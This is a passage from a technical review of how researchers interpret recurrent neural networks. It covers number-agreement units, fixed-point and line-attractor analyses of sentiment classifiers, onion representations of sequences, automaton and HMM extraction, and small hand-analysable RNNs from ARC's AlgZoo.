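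The networks behaved as predicted. When the two subjects differed in number, the networks got the form of the inner verb wrong more often than right, while accuracy on the outer verb stayed above chance. In the shorter *The sons that the girl loves avoid the farmer*, accuracy on the inner verb was also above chance, as expected if the short-range units can handle a verb right next to its subject.

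This is better evidence than another ablation, because the mechanism predicted a particular failure in sentences that were not used to find it. However, such sentences are rare in the training text, so the networks may have failed because they had seen too few examples. Lakretz and colleagues mention related networks trained on an artificial language with up to five levels of nesting, which failed only beyond the depth they had seen. This suggests that the capacity for nesting depends on the training data. The networks may have developed no second long-range store because such sentences are rare, and having only one store would explain why the errors follow the outer subject.

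Sixty-one native Italian speakers had to spot wrong verbs in the same kinds of sentence. Like the network, they did worse on the inner verb than on the outer one, but in the hardest sentences they stayed slightly above chance, while the network fell below it. Lengthening the inner dependency made the network more sensitive to the conflicting subject, but it didn't make people significantly more sensitive. The resemblance is weak evidence that people store grammatical number in the same way as the network.

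### Length, tense and gender in translation

A second case comes from translation networks, in which an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) credit Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) with finding units that track length in such networks. Such a unit could help the decoder stop at the right point.

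*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) explains why counting units can't fully account for how a network controls the length of its translations. These units should keep the probability of the end-of-sentence marker low until the translation is long enough. Yet Stahlberg and Byrne had found in 2019 that the most probable output was empty for up to half the sentences in a standard test. Ordinary translation software usually misses these empty outputs because it examines only a few candidates. A network can therefore contain a unit that tracks length and still assign too much probability to ending the translation immediately.

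Bau and colleagues wanted to find important units without deciding in advance what to look for. They reasoned that if separately trained networks develop similar units, those units probably do something useful. They trained 18 LSTM networks on United Nations documents, three for each of five target languages and three that simply copied English. For unit $i$ of network $m$, one of their scores is its strongest correlation with any unit $j$ of any other network $m'$:

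$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|$$

They checked the ranking by erasing units from the encoder's output and measuring BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. In an English–Spanish network, erasing the top 50 of the 500 units lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3. Many of the top units tracked a word's position in the sentence. Others responded to parentheses, dates or the start of a noun phrase.

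One unit in an English–Arabic network tended to be positive on present-tense verbs such as *recognizes* and negative on past-tense verbs such as *published*. It was also negative on *held*, which has no *-ed* ending, but it responded weakly to plural nouns such as *videos*, probably because of the final *s*. For each of the five target languages, at least one other network had a unit that correlated with this one at 0.5 or more in absolute value, although the best match in some networks was as low as 0.18. The strongest correlation in the networks that only copied English was 0.33, which is unsurprising because copying a verb doesn't require working out its tense.

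To change a translation, Bau and colleagues altered the activation of selected units on one source word and let the decoder continue. They chose these units with a classifier trained on labelled words, so the success rates don't test the correlation ranking. They counted a success when the corresponding word in the Spanish translation had the desired property:

| Change | Units altered | Success rate |
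|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

The best setting for changing tense lowered BLEU by about 2 points. Many of the failures on tense were partial. When Bau and colleagues tried to turn present into past, 42 per cent of the words came out with no tense. Altering more than five units did not improve the results for gender, and they suspect that the networks store number and gender in a more distributed way than tense.

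Some of their examples needed values far outside the hidden state's range of −1 to 1, such as −20 for tense in French and −50 in Chinese. These show that a unit can control tense, but not how much it normally does. The example for grammatical number, which used values within the range, is more convincing. Setting one unit to 0.125 changed the Spanish for "the interested parties" to "the interested party". At 0.5 the output was still singular but no longer made sense.

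### Do readable units matter more than unreadable ones?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, raised a general objection to studying readable units. They asked whether units that respond selectively to one class of input are more important to a network than units that don't. For each unit they computed

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

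where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then removed units one at a time and measured the rise in the loss.

A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage caused by removing it. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so selective units were, if anything, less important, though nearly all of the negative correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network for larger photographs, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues conclude that methods built on highly selective units may be misleading, and they include the sentiment neuron among their examples.

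All three were non-recurrent image classifiers. An image classifier doesn't have to hold a fact over many steps, which is what the number units do. Morcos and colleagues also point out that they measured selectivity for whole classes, not for features. Grammatical number is much more like a feature.

The agreement results show that a readable unit can be indispensable for a particular ability, but they don't refute the statistical claim. Lakretz and colleagues started with the units whose removal did the most damage and found that they were readable, whereas Morcos and colleagues started with selective units and measured how much damage removing them did. Both findings would hold in a network with two vital number units and a hundred others that were equally selective but dispensable. The ten short-range units partly resemble the dispensable group, since each tracks number but removing any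 one of them didn't impair agreement in easy sentences.

The choice of measure also matters. Morcos and colleagues used the loss over a whole test set. Removing the plural unit might barely change the loss over ordinary text, where few words are verbs separated from their subject by a noun of different number, but it lowers accuracy by 44 points on sentences built to test this case. One could answer the objection directly by correlating how strongly each of the 1,300 units tracks number with how much its removal harms agreement, but neither agreement paper reports this.

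### Is the single unit the right thing to analyse?

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that researchers must first choose which part of a network to examine, and that the analysis will fail if they choose wrongly. They cite the 2019 agreement study as an example of choosing individual neurons. Examining neurons one at a time reveals little if the network stores information along directions that don't line up with single units.

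One of their own examples is recurrent. They trained ten pairs of GRUs to reverse short lists of letters, with one GRU compressing the list into a vector $E$ and the other writing out the reversed list. They then approximated $E$ with a formula:

$$E \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for a letter and $r_i$ a vector for its position. The product $\otimes$ multiplies every coordinate of one by every coordinate of the other, and $W$ and $b$ map the sum into the network's space. When McCoy and colleagues counted positions from both ends of the list and gave the second GRU the approximation instead of the real vector, it still reversed at least 99.98 per cent of the lists correctly in every pair. Each letter in its position can affect every coordinate of $E$, and the formula includes no unit for the letter *M* or for third place, so a search through the units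 one by one could easily miss the structure.

An earlier comparison by Bau and colleagues supports this warning. They ranked both individual units and directions shared between networks, where each direction is a weighted combination of units. Erasing the top five directions lowered the BLEU score by about 15 points, roughly as much as erasing the top 50 units. These directions mostly identified particular words, whereas the top units often tracked position, a simpler property that the encoder may be able to represent with a few units.

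Single units turned out to be a good level at which to study long-distance agreement in an LSTM. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that this is because an LSTM gates each unit separately, but they leave testing this to future work.

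## What can be seen in the whole vector when single units are unreadable?

When single units are unreadable, researchers can treat the whole hidden state as one point and study how it moves. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a review was favourable. They plotted the activity of every unit in an LSTM over the first 150 tokens of a favourable review and an unfavourable one, and could not interpret the traces. But the state as a whole moved along a line, in one direction for praise and the other for complaints.

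Sussillo and Barak proposed the method behind this result in 2013, as Smith, Linderman and Sussillo recount in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021). The method treats the network as a dynamical system, a rule that turns each state into the next, and looks for states that the rule leaves almost unchanged.

### From saved states to time constants

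The researcher first runs the trained network over many texts and saves the state after every token (for an LSTM, both $c$ and $h$). Principal component analysis, which Elman proposed for drawing the path of the state, then ranks directions by how much the saved states vary along them. If the first two or three directions account for nearly all the variance, a plot along them shows most of the movement.

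The next step is to find the fixed points. With the weights frozen and the input set to zero, an optimiser starts from a state that the network has visited and adjusts the state itself to reduce

$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$$

Here $F$ is the network's update and $N$ is the number of units, so $q$ is the average squared change per unit in one step. It is zero at an exact fixed point. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues treated any point with $q$ below $10^{-8}$ as a fixed point. At such a point, a typical unit moves by less than 0.0001 per step. Even if it kept drifting in the same direction, it would move less than 0.02 over 175 words. These points are slow rather than exactly fixed, but the difference hardly matters over the length of a review.

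Close to a fixed point $h^*$, the update behaves almost like multiplication by a matrix:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J^{\mathrm{rec}}\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + J^{\mathrm{inp}}\,x_t$$

Each entry of the recurrent Jacobian $J^{\mathrm{rec}}$ gives the rate at which one unit's next value changes with another unit's current value. Each entry of the input Jacobian $J^{\mathrm{inp}}$ gives the rate at which a unit's next value changes with one coordinate of the input.

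The last step is to compute the eigenvectors of $J^{\mathrm{rec}}$. These are patterns across the units that the matrix rescales without changing their direction, and the scaling factor is the eigenvalue $\lambda$. After $k$ steps, a displacement along such a pattern has shrunk to a fraction $|\lambda|^k$ of its original size. Setting $|\lambda|^k = e^{-k/\tau}$ gives the time constant

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

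which is the number of tokens after which about 37 per cent of the displacement remains. The eigenvalue therefore does for a direction what the forget gate does for a single LSTM unit:

| $\lvert\lambda\rvert$ | Time constant in tokens | Left after 175 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 84% |
| 0.99 | about 100 | 17% |
| 0.9 | about 9.5 | about one part in 100 million |
| 0.5 | about 1.4 | practically nothing |

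A network with one unit and no input, $h_t = \tanh(w h_{t-1})$, is small enough to analyse by hand. With $w = 0.99$, its only fixed point is 0, where the update has a slope of 0.99, so a small value fades with a time constant of about 100 steps. With $w = 2$, it has three fixed points, 0 and about ±0.96. The slope at 0 is 2, so any small displacement doubles at the next step. The slope at ±0.96 is only 0.17, so the state recovers from a disturbance almost at once. The unit can therefore store one bit indefinitely, although its time constant at either stable point is less than one step. A short time constant doesn't always mean a short memory, because a network can also store information in *which* stable point it occupies.

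A line attractor is a row of nearly fixed points, with one eigenvalue close to 1 for movement along the row and smaller eigenvalues for all other directions. When an input pushes the state along the row, the state stays at its new position, which can therefore store a running total.

### A running total of praise and complaint

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues looked for such a line in plain RNNs, LSTMs, GRUs and update-gate RNNs, a simpler relative of the GRU. They trained each type on Yelp reviews, IMDB reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In their main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three principal components explained about 90 per cent of the variance in the hidden states over 1,000 test reviews. The states of an untrained LSTM on the same reviews filled many more dimensions, so the low dimensionality came from training.

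The researchers found about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture. In the Yelp LSTM, these lay along a curve that ran in nearly the same direction as the output weights, so a position on the curve corresponded to a prediction. When the researchers started the network from a state it had visited and gave it no further input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. The slowest mode at the fixed points lasted about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so only a few modes could retain an opinion from the first sentence until the end.

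When the network processes the review *The food was amazing. The service was horrible.*, the state starts near the middle of the line, and *the* hardly moves it. *Amazing* pushes it partly along the line and partly in other directions. The sideways movement soon fades, but the movement along the line remains. The neutral words that follow change little, and then *horrible* pushes the state back towards the negative end. If the two pushes are equally strong, the state ends near the middle, where the prediction is neither clearly positive nor clearly negative.

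In the linear approximation, the effect of a word $x$ on the state $k$ steps later is a sum over the eigenvectors:

$$\sum_{a=1}^{N} \lambda_a^k \; r_a \left(\ell_a^{\top} J^{\mathrm{inp}} x\right)$$

The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how much of the word's push enters mode $a$, and the right eigenvector $r_a$ gives the direction in which that mode moves the state. For the slowest mode, the term in brackets had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was close to zero for neutral ones. That mode's right eigenvector pointed along the row of fixed points. A line attractor requires both results, and a plot of the states alone would not have established either.

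The path can be simple even when the unit traces look chaotic, because many weak signals can add up to a clear one, as they did in the random sets of 100 units that beat the sentiment neuron. If 100 units contribute equally to the line's direction, a step of 1 along it moves each unit by only 0.1, some up and others down, which is easy to miss in any single trace.

A single unit's drift might still be visible over a whole review. The traces do look "inscrutable" at a glance, but Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues don't report how well the best single unit would have predicted the label.

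The accuracy figures also make the result less surprising. A bag-of-words classifier, which adds up one weight per word and ignores word order, scored 93.4 per cent on Yelp, compared with 95.1 for the LSTM and 95.8 for the GRU. On IMDB it scored 88.5 per cent and beat all four kinds of recurrent network. The task needs little more than a weighted count of words, and a line attractor is a natural way for a recurrent network to keep one. But counting can't explain why the LSTM and GRU did about two points better on Yelp. The researchers guessed that the networks had some further mechanism for phrases such as *not bad*.

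### Finding the effect of *not*

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for that mechanism in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words of each test review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4 points, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words model, so the GRU was using word order.

An initial experiment used a GRU trained on an invented language with known correct answers. One word doubled the value of the next word, as *extremely* might, and another reversed the value of the next four, as *not* might. The trained GRU had a line attractor, and both words pushed its state off the line. The state stayed off the line for one step after the doubling word and four steps after the reversing word, exactly as long as each word was supposed to have an effect.

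Nobody had marked which words work this way in real reviews, so the researchers measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian, the network's sensitivity to its next input. Most words barely changed it. The exceptions included *not*, *never*, *very* and *definitely*, along with less obvious words such as *zero*, *poisoning* and *worst*. *Zero* makes sense here because of phrases such as *zero stars*.

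As in the invented language, these modifiers pushed the state sideways. While the state was off the line, the words that followed had a different effect. After *extremely*, positive and negative words both moved the prediction further. After *not*, positive words moved it in a more negative direction and negative words in a more positive one. The state then returned to the line over five to ten tokens.

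Two directions contained 96.2 per cent of the variance among the displaced states, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo conclude that the effects last for tens of tokens, which seems too long. Even along the slower direction, a displacement decaying at the average rate would shrink to 10 per cent of its original size after ten tokens and 1 per cent after twenty.

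These excursions lie outside the first two principal components, so the standard plot of the states does not show them. They are brief and add little to the total variance, but the network depends on them to process *not good* correctly. Anyone who relied on the plot would have concluded that the network only counts words. The researchers found the missing directions by examining how the network would respond to its next input, rather than only where its states were most spread out.

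They then tested whether the network depended on these two directions by removing them from the state at every step. This disrupted its handling of modifiers but left the running total of positive and negative words intact. They also found that the GRU's learned starting state lay far from the line, in a position that made the opening words of a review count for more. Removing the two directions from the starting state alone caused 68 more errors on the test set, or 0.17 points. Removing two random directions made no difference.

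Finally, they built the mechanism into a bag-of-words model. After a modifier, the model corrects the weights of the following words by an amount that decays exponentially. The fullest version also treats the beginning and end of a review specially. It scored 95.63 per cent on Yelp, compared with 93.57 for the ordinary bag of words and 95.84 for the GRU. Modifiers and position can therefore account for about 90 per cent of the GRU's advantage. The removal experiment makes it likely that the GRU works the same way, though the accuracy of a separately trained model doesn't prove it.

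### Triangles, planes and saddle points

A line can store the balance between two classes. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) looked for the equivalent structure with more classes. They invented a language with one neutral word and one evidence word for each class, and labelled each text by its most frequent evidence word. With three classes, the fixed points formed a triangle, and each evidence word pushed the state towards its own corner. With four, they formed a tetrahedron. With up to ten classes, more than 95 per cent of the variance lay in $N-1$ dimensions, where $N$ is now the number of classes. Networks trained on real news articles produced less regular versions of the same shapes.

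The softmax at the output explains the missing dimension. Class scores of 5, 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as 7, 5 and 3, so the network can ignore the total evidence and track only the differences. The network can't do this when a text can have several labels at once, because each label needs its own total. For two independent labels, the fixed points formed a square.

The states of a network trained on Yelp ratings of one to five stars spread over a plane, although a single number from bad to good might seem enough for such a scale. Two dimensions held more than 98 per cent of the variance. One roughly tracked whether a word was favourable and the other how strong it was. With both, a word such as *okay* could count as evidence for three stars, and *horrible* had a different effect from several uses of *poor*.

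Aitken and colleagues could predict these dimensions from the data alone by counting how often each word appeared in each class and measuring how many independent patterns the counts contained. The shape of the fixed points therefore reflects the training data as well as the task. It also depends on the training settings, since a strong penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions.

They tried five measures of dimension and kept the two that best matched the theoretical prediction, so the close match is weaker evidence for the $N-1$ rule than an independent test would be. Principal component analysis can also overstate the dimension because it finds only flat subspaces. If the states lie along a strongly curved line, it will give two or more dimensions even though one number is enough to locate each state.

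More recent results depart from the rule. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, trained small networks to recognise what the user of a voice assistant wants, such as playing music or hearing the weather forecast. The dataset, SNIPS, has seven intents with roughly equal numbers of examples. Besides stable points, they found saddle points, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others. The counts varied with the type and size of the network:

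| Network | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Plain RNN, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

None of these networks has a stable point for each of the seven intents, so they can't be classifying queries by settling into a different one for each. But in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues report that the final states form seven well-separated groups, each closely aligned with one intent's output weights. A query such as *Play twenties on Groove Shark* ends after a few words, so the network probably answers while its state is still moving. If the network kept running without input, some of the groups would eventually have to merge, unless the search missed some stable points.

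The hidden states also occupied fewer dimensions than the six predicted for seven classes. In networks with 20 units, four or five dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance. A network needs all six only if it tracks every difference between the class scores. To choose a class, it only needs each class to have the highest score in some region of the state space, and seven output vectors spaced evenly around a circle would achieve that in two dimensions.

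The 2026 paper also covers ATIS, a set of real enquiries about air travel in which almost 74 per cent of the examples are labelled *flight*. A GRU with 64 units reached 93.7 per cent accuracy on the 16 intents examined, but its F1 score, which can range from 0 to 1, was 0.97 for flights and 0 for meals, an intent with only six training examples. The common intents formed distinct groups of states, while most of the rare ones overlapped in a single dense region. This overlap shows how the failure on rare intents appears inside the network, though the shortage of examples probably caused it.

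### How far the linear picture can be trusted

A linear approximation is accurate only near the point where the researcher computes it. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues compared the Yelp LSTM with its linearised version and found an error of about 10 per cent after a single step. Over many steps the errors built up and the two paths separated. The linearised LSTM was also a much less accurate classifier than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, so the linearised version's poor accuracy came from accumulated error, not from the limits of linear models. The line attractor summarises the LSTM's behaviour well, but it can't replace the network. It also wasn't universal, since the plain RNN trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation.

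The zero input is also a simplification, because a network reading a review receives a word at every step. The researchers repeated the analysis with the average word vector as input and got similar results, but that vector was almost zero, so the check was weak.

Smith and colleagues point out another difficulty, which is that the search produces a set of fixed points but no rule for which one to use at a given state, and the nearest may not be the best. They address this by training the approximation alongside the network. A small additional network takes the current state and outputs a point to linearise around. A second model then updates its state using the linear approximation at that point, so it switches from one linear rule to another as its state changes. Training pushes the original network and the second model to solve the task and stay close to each other, and pushes the chosen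 points to be nearly fixed.

One test used a GRU that had to remember the latest value of three separate on-off signals. The trained network had eight fixed points, one for each combination of values. The switching model could follow entire sequences by itself, whereas the standard approximation had to restart from the GRU's true state at every step to avoid large errors. However, the extra training terms also change the GRU, making its behaviour easier to describe with linear rules. The method is therefore useful for designing a network to be understood, but not for explaining one that has already been trained.

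The clearest maps also come from fairly easy tasks. The networks in these studies classified texts or solved small artificial problems, and none was a language model. Aitken and colleagues say that accumulating evidence can't solve language modelling or translation by itself, although it may be part of a solution. A language model has to track the topic, any open quotations and whether the subject is singular or plural, all at once, and use them at different times, so a two-dimensional plot is unlikely to capture everything it tracks.

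Other researchers summarise the activity of the whole state without mapping it. In *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ren and Feng (2026) trained LSTMs with 8 to 128 units on IMDB reviews and measured "avalanches" of activity, an idea borrowed from neuroscience. They counted a unit as active when it was unusually far from its average, and defined an avalanche as an unbroken run of tokens with at least one unit active at each token. In the smallest networks, avalanche sizes followed a power law up to a cut-off, a pattern associated with systems on the boundary between activity that dies out and activity that grows. Larger networks generally didn't show this pattern.

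The comparison between network sizes is doubtful, because a larger network has more chances to contain an active unit. If units were independent and normally distributed, and counted as active when more than 1.5 standard deviations from their mean, all 8 units of a small network would be silent at 32 per cent of tokens. All 128 units of a large one would almost never be silent together, so its avalanches would hardly ever end. Ren and Feng also estimated how quickly activity fades, which doesn't require silent periods. In the smallest networks, activity faded by an estimated factor close to 0.9 per token, a time constant of about 9.5 tokens. The factor was lower in larger networks. These statistics describe how long activity persists, but not what information it carries.

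### When no direction holds the information

Principal components, eigenvectors and linear probes all look for directions in the state space. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes GRUs that stored a sequence in a way these methods can miss. The networks read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30, then had to repeat them in order. Those with 48 units repeated 95 per cent of the sequences perfectly, and those with 128 or more almost never made a mistake.

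The researchers first expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace, a group of directions reserved for it. To test this, they ran a network on two sequences, copied the contents of the supposed subspace for one or more positions from the first state into the second, and let the network continue. If the hypothesis was right, the output should change only at those positions. They used training to search for the best subspaces while keeping the GRU's weights fixed. They then tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols, but neither idea worked for the smallest networks.

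The gates suggested a third possibility, that small networks distinguish positions by the size of each symbol's contribution to the state instead of its direction. In a GRU with 1,024 units, the gates of different units closed sharply at different positions, so each group of units kept the symbol it had just received. In one with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each later symbol entered the state at a smaller scale. The researchers concluded that the small networks did work this way, and called the result an onion representation because one has to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

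Decimal numbers work in a similar way. The digits 3, 7 and 2 can be stored together as 3.72. Changing the 7 to a 5 is easy, because it only requires subtracting 0.2. But no formula of the form $ax + b$ returns the middle digit of every such number, since one first has to remove the digit in front of it. In the GRU, a vector for each symbol replaces the digit, and a learned scale for each position replaces the factor of ten. Csordás and colleagues edited a stored symbol by subtracting its scaled vector and adding that of another symbol. The table gives the percentage of successful interventions for each hypothesis, by number of units:

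| What the intervention changed | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each symbol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| A symbol's vector at the scale of its position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The evidence for a non-linear code is the failures in the first two rows. The edit in the bottom row also works in the largest networks, which have linear subspaces, so its success alone would not show that a network lacks them. The failures might have meant only that the search for subspaces doesn't work in small networks. To check this, the researchers trained a small control network that did not receive its own previous outputs while repeating the sequence, and the search succeeded there.

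The small networks may use this code because they lack space. Nine separate subspaces would have about five dimensions each in a network with 48 units, compared with about 57 in one with 512. The sequences were also random, so the networks could not save space by exploiting regularities, as a network trained on real text can. The experiment proves that gradient training can produce such a code, but it is only weak evidence of how common the code is in networks trained on language.

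A linear probe may fail to recover information that the hidden state still contains. The formula that McCoy and colleagues fitted to their list-reversing GRUs gives each position its own vector, whereas an onion representation gives each position only its own scale. A linear probe for the fifth symbol could therefore do badly on a small GRU with an onion representation, even though the network later repeats that symbol correctly.

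## Has any recurrent network been explained completely?

A labelled unit or a map of fixed points explains part of what a recurrent network does. A complete explanation could replace the network without any loss. The oldest attempts at one replace the hidden state with a machine that has only a few states. The quotation unit built by hand above is close to such a machine, because two states, "outside" and "inside", describe it fully.

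### From hidden vectors to a finite automaton

A machine of this kind is called a deterministic finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, including one starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a sequence if it is in one of them after reading the last symbol. To extract an automaton from a trained network, a researcher can record many hidden vectors, group them into clusters, treat each cluster as a state and note which cluster follows which for each input symbol.

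The result depends on how the hidden states are grouped. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes two older methods. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided each unit's range into equal intervals. With 50 units and only two intervals each, that makes $2^{50}$ cells, or about a quadrillion. Other researchers used k-means, which sorts vectors into a preset number of clusters. Both methods fix the groups before extraction begins, so they can't correct a group that mixes states from which the network would respond differently to the same later input.

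Weiss and colleagues refine the groups during extraction. They use L\*, an algorithm from 1987 that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the network accepts a given string, which only requires running the network. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string and, if not, asks for a string on which they differ. Equivalence queries probably can't be answered exactly for a trained network, so they use the hidden vectors to approximate the answers.

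Their program starts with a single region that covers every possible hidden vector, then explores the regions and the proposed automaton in parallel. Suppose that the network classifies strings by whether their parentheses balance, and that `((` and `(((` lead to the same region but to different states of the automaton. Some continuation must make the automaton accept from one state and reject from the other, in this case `))`. The program therefore runs `(())` and `((())` through the network. It returns a string to L\* as a counterexample only when the network and the automaton classify that string differently. If both accept the first string and reject the second, the region is too coarse and the program splits it.

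Weiss and colleagues first tested the method on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages over the symbols 0 and 1. They trained one GRU on each and recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds every time. They then trained 54 GRUs and LSTMs on languages generated by random automata, and recovered the exact target language in 36 cases. For GRUs trained on ten-state automata, the extracted machines agreed with the networks on an average of at least 99.8 per cent of random strings at every length tested, up to 1,000 symbols. Dividing each unit's range in two didn't produce a complete automaton for these networks even in 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata it produced often had more than 60,000 states.

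These tests favour the method. A small automaton had generated each language, and Weiss and colleagues kept only networks that had learned it almost perfectly, so a small automaton matching each network very likely existed.

### When no small automaton fits

Balanced parentheses are harder, because an automaton with a fixed number of states can't count to an unlimited depth. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU on strings nested up to 11 deep. Each counterexample added one more level to the automaton, which reached a depth of eight after 400 seconds and matched the network's classifications on 99.98 per cent of the training strings. With random sampling for counterexamples instead, the automaton reached only a depth of two and matched on 87.12 per cent. The better search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, although the GRU had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training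 strings correctly.

Extraction failed more clearly on an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses. The LSTM had made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, yet the search soon found that it accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. After about three minutes, L\* produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance, and the next refinement ran out of time. The extraction showed that the LSTM had not learned the intended rule, but did not show what it had learned instead. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent this network.

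An automaton is also a poor way to describe a network that keeps a running total, as the sentiment classifiers with line attractors do. Even a counter that rises or falls by one at each of 175 words needs 351 states, one for each total from −175 to 175. Each independent yes-or-no fact also doubles the number of states, so an automaton would need $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states to track ten facts that a network could store in ten units. A small automaton is therefore unlikely to replace a language model, which has to track many things at once.

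Agreement between the automaton and the partition doesn't prove that either matches the network. In one of the LSTM experiments, the search stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network badly. Even a perfect automaton describes only which sequences the network accepts, not how the weights produce that behaviour.

### Fitting a hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model (HMM) also has a short list of states, but it moves between them with fixed probabilities, and each state produces observations from its own probability distribution. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, recorded the hidden vectors of a character-level LSTM and fitted an HMM with 20 states to them. They modelled the vectors from each state with a bell-shaped distribution that had its own centre and spread. They started from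 k-means clusters, then alternated between assigning vectors to states and updating the probabilities.

They chose 20 states because the first 20 principal components captured almost all the variance in the vectors. But the number of directions doesn't determine the number of states. Three independent on-off directions produce eight clusters, while a line attractor needs only one direction and may have no clusters.

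The fitted model predicted text poorly. On Shakespeare, it gave the correct next character a typical probability of 6.5 per cent (the exponential of its average log-likelihood). An HMM with 20 states trained directly on the text reached 8.2 per cent, and an LSTM with 20 units reached 13.1 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the fitted model was trained to describe hidden vectors, not to predict characters. Still, a model that predicts so much worse than an LSTM can't substitute for one. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez left the fitted model out of a later version of the paper.

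Both versions include a hybrid, in which an HMM learns from the text first and a small LSTM then fills the gaps in its predictions. On Linux code, a ten-state HMM separated the spaces in comments and indentation from other spaces. The ten LSTM units mostly tracked comment characters, which suggested a distributed representation. The hybrid predicted slightly better than an LSTM of the same size, with an average log-likelihood of −2.14 against −2.17. The hybrid is a new network, and although its HMM is readable, its LSTM still needs an explanation.

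### Three networks that find the second-largest number

Another approach is to start with networks small enough to analyse weight by weight. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, presents a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on RNNs that read $n$ numbers, one at a time, and report the position of the second largest. With $d$ hidden units, the network computes

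$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t), \qquad \text{scores} = W^{oh}h_n$$

starting from $h_0 = 0$. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The highest of the $n$ scores is the network's answer. The three matrices contain $d^2$, $d$ and $nd$ weights, and there are no bias terms:

| Hidden units | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
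| 2 | 2 | 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 | about 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 16 + 4 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 256 + 16 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% |

With only two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. ARC gives a set of weights, written by hand, that always finds it:

$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

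If the numbers are 5 and 3, the hidden state is (5, 0) after the first number and (0, 2) after the second. The scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly chooses the second position. In general, the final state is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_0)$ in one unit and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)$ in the other, and whichever unit is positive shows which number is smaller.

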